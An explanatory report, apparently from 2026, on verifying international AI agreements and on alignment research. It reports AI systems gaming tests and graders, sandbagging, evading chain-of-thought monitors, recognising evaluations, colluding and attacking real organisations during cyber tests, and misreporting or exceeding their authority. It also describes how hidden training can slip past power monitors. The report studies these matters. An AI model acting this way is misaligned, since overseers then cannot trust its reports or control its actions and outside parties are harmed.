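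The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force. Under it, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Agreement would not have achieved much, because negotiators had already weakened the draft. They had removed, among other things, references to a successor to New START and to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next review is in 2031.

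On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, but that President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, only about 1,700 of them deployed on strategic missiles and bombers. The American government also wants to limit Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. If the talks get that far, negotiators will need a way to check warheads in storage, and research done now could have one ready.

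## Prototype tools for verifying AI agreements

Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they have no proven way to check what the chips in a data centre are computing. A government that agreed to slow its own AI companies would want to check that its rivals were slowing too, since it could fall behind if it held back alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause.

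Many proposals would limit training but not inference, which is the use of the finished model. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superhuman AI, proposed a much stricter international agreement. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the agreement would monitor large training runs and restrict or prohibit them, while still allowing inference. Inspectors would therefore have to tell training from inference, although both can run on the same chips.

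### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. A company or state would declare what it had used its chips for. Inspectors would then check whether the declaration was true, whether the declared models met the agreed rules, whether the same data centres had done any undeclared work, and whether there were any undeclared chips.

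Accounting for chip-hours could help rule out undeclared work. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed declared work that needed 6.5 million, at most 0.7 million would be left, the output of about 970 chips running all month. They could ask whether that was enough for a prohibited training run. To confirm the declared work, they might rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust.

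Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six possible layers of verification.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network | A copy of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
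| Physical sensors, such as power meters | An outside estimate of how much work the chips did | Needs trusted computers to rerun declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries may be unable to confirm it |

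Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If six independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, it would escape all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But the layers would not be fully independent, because a government that could silence its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, while Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

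### Physical access in place of technology

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could instead prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers, but they would probably need better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

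Inspectors would look for hidden chips by following the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. The chip industry has few suppliers, so governments can monitor it more easily, whereas a developer may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Chips sold before the monitoring began would be harder to trace, and inspectors would have to rely partly on what the owners reported.

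Access could also let inspectors prevent some large training runs instead of having to detect them. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than it takes to send a chatbot's replies. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only a slow link out of each group. The chips could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

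### Trials on single chips

A sensor would be less intrusive than a resident inspector. A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does, and in 2026 several groups tested whether those changes reveal hidden training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was generating text, reading users' prompts and idling. Software learned the pattern of current during this work, then scored each five-second window by how much it differed from that pattern. Its examples included no AI training, so Kimpson did not have to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise it.

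The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text generation and 0.1 percent of idle time. Kimpson measured the detection rate on recordings from the development stage, which may make the method look better than it is.

A separate day's recordings gave a fairer test. The software monitored continuously and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. Kimpson had hidden training episodes lasting from about five seconds to four minutes within that day's ordinary inference. The software detected all 188 episodes that were recorded in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median excludes the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. More importantly, all 188 used the same kind of concealment, and nobody adjusted it to evade the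 detector.

The method also depends on its reference, the recordings that show the software what declared work looks like and set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. These false alarms would at least show inspectors that something was wrong. Other faults gave no warning. With one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on legitimate work. If the operator deliberately corrupted the reference, the monitor could fail in the same way.

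Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording of the references, spread it over several days and test the monitor with work they know to be training. In a rough check, a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A test with known training exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17 percent of it, but the same test would have missed a subtler fault. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they must know that a reference warhead is genuine.

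An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what had happened. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during calculations that had nothing to do with AI, because nobody had declared them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. They made 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200 chip, 680 of them of disguised training. The software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. They then tested it on four disguises, each time leaving the tested disguise out of the labelled examples. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the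 fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Their software performed worse on someone else's recordings. Kimpson tested both published versions, and one labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of those windows but missed one hidden training run entirely. The two laboratories had set up their equipment differently, but inspectors would also encounter chips and software unlike those in the laboratory.

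Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors already inside Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, some with eight chips working together, and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they alternately improved the detector and the methods of disguising training. Accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases ranged from 43 to 87 percent. This method costs almost nothing and covers far more hardware than the other two trials. However, the operator controls the sensors, so the results hold only if the chips can prevent false readings.

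### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and ran on a single chip. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips in a large data centre would raise more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because the chip was in use for only about 28 minutes of that time. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms on single chips, since training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months, but the trial did not test such a rule. A commercial operator would also have many more kinds of work to declare, and the monitor's reference would have to include all of them.

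One meter on the building's power supply would avoid the need to monitor each chip. Single-chip trials provide little evidence of what such a meter would record. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. A chip running alone has no results to exchange, and its power varies by only about 0.4 percent with each training step.

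In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre. Their software searched five-minute stretches of power readings for the repeating pattern that AI training produces. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

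A 1 percent rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each honest site, because a day contains 288 five-minute stretches. The researchers therefore combined the readings into one test that should wrongly flag only about one honest site in a thousand. The most effective hiding method they found concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute stretches, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that method also needed 81 to 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, which would mean using nearly twice as many chips or taking nearly twice as long.

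These results come from a simulation, which the researchers could not check against measurements from a real site because companies keep such measurements private. The software also identifies training only by its rhythm, and some legitimate inference may have a similar one.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder. The energy needed for one operation varies widely, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether power readings could limit hidden work on single A100s, an older Nvidia chip. They assumed that inspectors had a perfect power meter and could confirm the declared work. Even so, they hid extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity, and they could not rule out that an operator could hide as much as 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100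 because a chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind its operator declared.

With several more restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent. These include requiring inspectors to rerun the declared work and to know the chip's running speed, which they cannot yet measure dependably from outside. If these figures held across 10,000 chips, an operator could hide the output of 4,100 chips at the demonstrated 41 percent and at most 590 at the 5.9 percent limit. Kimpson and colleagues call the calculation for a whole facility an open question, because an operator can choose how to divide work among its chips.

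### A gateway for everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data centre's connections to the outside world instead of its chips. A gateway on every cable that enters or leaves would calculate a hash for each batch of traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later choose some at random. The operator would then have to supply the original data to a secure facility, where computers would rerun the computation and check that the results match.

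Random checks can be efficient. If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, however many records there are. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because splitters in the optical cables let each side see what the other's equipment sends.

Nobody has built the gateway. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. But other engineers have built some of the components at full speed, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

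A finished gateway would make the results of secret computation hard to remove from the building, but it would not stop the computation. In the team's worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so inspectors would have to watch the site for other connections.

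### Measuring what a model can do

Even if inspectors could count every operation in every data centre, they would still need to know how dangerous the resulting models were, and the amount of computation is only a rough guide to that. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed 8 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must separately assess whether such a technical rule reduces the danger.

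An agreement could limit AI models' abilities directly, but then inspectors would have to measure them. They would need to confirm that they were testing the model the developer actually used, and secure hardware might help with that. Even so, Scher and Thiergart think many important properties may remain impossible to verify, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which the next section covers.

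METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate rose from about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, its limit could be 20 hours or 200. An agreement to pause once a model could do a week's work, about 40 hours, would therefore have no dependable trigger.

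METR could add longer tasks, but preparing them takes a lot of work. Timing three skilled people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, so the new tasks could be out of date soon after they were ready. This part of the problem is a technical bottleneck, because governments that agreed on such a limit tomorrow could not reliably check it.

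### Whether tools or political will is missing

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for verification tools, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has also made proposals for them. People who disagree about whether to slow AI can support this work, since having a tool does not oblige anyone to use it. MIRI argues for starting now because most of the methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart prioritise registering existing chips, building data centres that rival states both trust, and attaching secure monitoring devices to chips. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

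The opposing view is that governments lack the will to use the tools they already have. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras with existing technology, yet no leading AI power appears to have offered to let foreign inspectors do so. This is despite the United States and China agreeing in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. The nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent, since better detection did not lead to a comprehensive treaty for decades.

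This view is right that better sensors will not create an agreement by themselves, but it overlooks the political obstacles to relying on physical access instead. Inspections would let foreign officials into the buildings where companies keep their most valuable secrets, and many governments would refuse for that reason alone. A power meter outside the building, or a list of hashes, reveals much less. Better tools could therefore make an agreement easier for governments to accept, as well as easier to enforce. The tools also need to be developed in advance, because if an accident suddenly made governments willing to sign, they could not use a device that still needed two years of development.

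Baker and colleagues suggest running pilot programmes, including voluntary ones by companies, and having outside experts try to defeat the tools. A pilot in one working data centre would supply the measurements that the simulations lack. It would also test the political argument, because if a company or government refused to allow even a power meter at one site, inadequate technology would be an unlikely reason.

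## Controlled experiments on aligning AI models

A power meter might show that a company has stopped training new models, but not whether the models already in use do what people intend. Developers need to know whether they can make present models behave well, and whether the same methods would work on superhuman AI, whose work people could not check. Researchers can experiment on present models directly, but for superhuman AI they have only stand-ins, usually experiments in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one.

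### Training against known faults

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to *scheme*. A model schemes when it behaves well under supervision while secretly pursuing something else. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that the training only partially stopped models from concealing their intentions or underperforming on purpose. Even this partial success is hard to interpret, because mentions of the test often appeared in the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When the researchers removed this awareness of the test, misbehaviour reliably increased, so some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

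In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's rules). For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five public benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

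The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another would score 20 percent (the square root of 0.8 × 0.05), whereas an ordinary average would give 42.5 percent. An agent therefore gained little by doing well on only one benchmark.

All ten faults became less common, even on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the best methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults did not disappear, though, and on flattery, runs with the complete set-up closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

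For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing their own ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150. When a fault has good benchmarks, skilled labour no longer seems to limit progress on it. The benchmarks may limit it instead, since agents that trained against only one produced improvements that did not carry over. A funder might therefore achieve more by paying for several independent tests of a newly discovered fault than by paying for another training method.

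Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The monitor and the agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4 percent includes only cheating that one copy of the model caught in others.

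### Lessons that spread

Fixing faults one at a time is harder if training on one task changes behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had preregistered. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of author who writes such code, as well as how to write it.

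The same paper tested this explanation on a Chinese model with 14 billion parameters. It found a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training. Suppressing the pattern throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without the harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

That promising result came from one model, and the repair was less complete in a larger one with 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the larger model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty made it more honest than it was originally, but more than 20 percent of its answers were still misaligned. *Not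 All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that such rates change substantially when a different AI model judges the same answers. The paper describes the spreading effect as well established across types of model and its cause as an open question.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

Good behaviour learned in training might also carry over to new situations. OpenAI penalised cheating while training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, then tested whether the model also avoided cheating in unfamiliar situations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

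| Misbehaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data in a research task (Apollo's test) | 36% | 0.17% |

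OpenAI built the tests of refused commands and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned them. The planted target imitated the circumstances in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that July.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions prevented most of the attacks, but users of a general-purpose agent will not think of every prohibition in advance.

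Weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up early, but OpenAI found it difficult to encourage that persistence while keeping the model within its limits. Giving up the launch was a safety tax in the sense used in the race models.

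The decision shows that alignment tests can catch a problem and that a company will sometimes act on them. It also shows that good behaviour in one version does not guarantee it in the next, even from the same company. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI would keep the underlying model, look for the cause and train again with rewards for the right behaviour. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

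### Tests that models recognise

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a leading model for this reason.

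The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Anthropic looks for this awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its writing. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness influenced a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the influence made behaviour better or worse.

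In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test, stating that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single test, and peralice calls it very tentative.

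OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did so less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions did so 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The real situations matched the test only approximately.

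A test can therefore be wrong in either direction, but the dangerous error is making a model look safer than it is. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can identify an aligned model if models can respond to signs of testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. It should fail about ten of 1,000 tests if it recognises none of them, but if it recognises 99 percent, it has about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000.

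This also complicates comparisons between companies. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports measurements by the security firm Gray Swan of how often models sought a high score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent. Peralice's result suggests that part of Fable 5.2's low score could come from recognising the test. If the rates can be taken at face value, some developers are not using methods that others already have, and the gap is a problem of will or delivery.

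Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replays real coding tasks with a new model and uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. On 54,218 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The improvement was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor.

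### Weaker overseers and stronger models

All of these experiments depended on someone who could tell good behaviour from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to preserve that ability when the AI is more capable than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games between models of different strengths, in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. The paper measures the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points behind an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

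From the results they estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system with a general rating 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
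| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chances fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check in the chain has to succeed, which limits the benefit. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 200 points when both sides are equally able, and the system to be checked is 500 points more able. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15 percent of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43 percent of the time, so both succeed 18 percent of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to 16 percent.

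Debate did best of the oversight games because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The game results come from older models, some of them role-playing, so they are a poor guide to the actual odds of oversight failing. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest choosing forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it is checking.

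### What debate adds

The idea behind debate is that a judge who cannot find a mistake may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Early tests such as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer it has been assigned. The debaters were not trained to debate, although the theory guarantees good supervision only after such training.

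*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a model argues without an opponent, on programming problems. When the judge was a smaller model than the debaters, debate improved its score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 0.140 over consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge was as large as the debaters, the gain was 0.033, mainly because the larger judge already did better under consultancy.

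*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) went further and used the judge's verdicts to train the model. A weakened judge became unreliable more easily as training continued. Letting the model reply to its critic made up for much of this, and the weakened judge then produced nearly the same accuracy as a normal judge that was given only the answer and the criticism.

Debate may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3 percent for the weakest judge and worsened them by about 3 percent for two stronger ones. These differences come from a single pair of models, as a second pair showed no significant differences between judges. Both methods assume that the two models do not cooperate to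 mislead the judge.

Chen and colleagues had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was almost as capable as Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

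### Reading a model's reasoning

Supervisors who cannot judge a model's answer might still catch it misbehaving by reading its chain of thought. This is one of the few checks that could keep working as models improve, provided the reasoning stays honest and complete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor; its reasoning contained less incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform without being detected, it succeeded, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

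Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than its predecessor, scoring 60.9 percent on OpenAI's measure, up from 16.1 percent, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI has not established why this control increased. Astra also needs written reasoning less, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete without any may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI did not find the model hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, which limits evasion to tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning.

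These findings weaken one of OpenAI's results. The company counted misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by judging the model's chain of thought, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could reflect reasoning that reveals less. This affects the table of tests less, since attacking a forbidden target is visible in the model's actions. OpenAI says that if later generations lose as much monitorability, it would soon be much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 Astra card reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

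### Research whose errors nobody notices

Developers may eventually hand the search for better alignment methods to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could fail even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a system is safe. The agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was aligned. Chen and colleagues accept that their success was on faults that benchmarks can measure and may not extend to such tasks.

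Nobody has tested any of these methods on a system whose work people could not check. The debate experiments imitate this situation by using a judge less capable than the debaters, but the researchers know the right answers and can count the judge's mistakes. With superhuman AI, they would often not know the right answers, except in fields where a machine can verify the result, such as formal mathematical proof. Researchers can widen the gap between judge and debaters and measure how quickly performance falls, but they cannot tell from this whether the trend would continue once they can no longer score the experiment.

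## Which known AI safety measures developers and governments apply

Developers know several precautions that work on current AI models, such as cutting a test off from the internet, having a monitor read the model's reasoning, and stopping a run when an alarm goes off. Two sets of break-ins in 2026 showed that leading companies did not always take these precautions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

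In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but about 1,200 of them left each other messages on a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

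The incident happened partly because developers have not eliminated this kind of cheating by AI models, despite studying it for a decade. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

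The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI could not have fixed these in advance, but it could have kept the package server off the internet, so that a single flaw would not have been enough for the agents to get out.

Developers could have prevented other failures without new science. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, and they decided the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the agents overloaded the server on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it, but the managers in charge did not understand that agents had been cooperating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

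OpenAI already had monitors reading the reasoning of many models in training, but it did not run them on this test. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI deliberately left off other safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, but those safeguards could also have distorted the measurement. A monitor that only observed the models would not have distorted it, so its absence is harder to excuse.

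### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, but the search took only two days.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have exposed the mistake.

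The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three cases.

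Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The later account is more convincing, because a badly configured machine does not explain why a model would knowingly attack a real company.

| What went wrong | What could have prevented it | Already known? |
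|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents cheated when tasks were impossible | Training that reliably teaches a model to stop | No |
| Unknown flaws gave the agents a way onto the internet | Keeping the package server offline | Yes |
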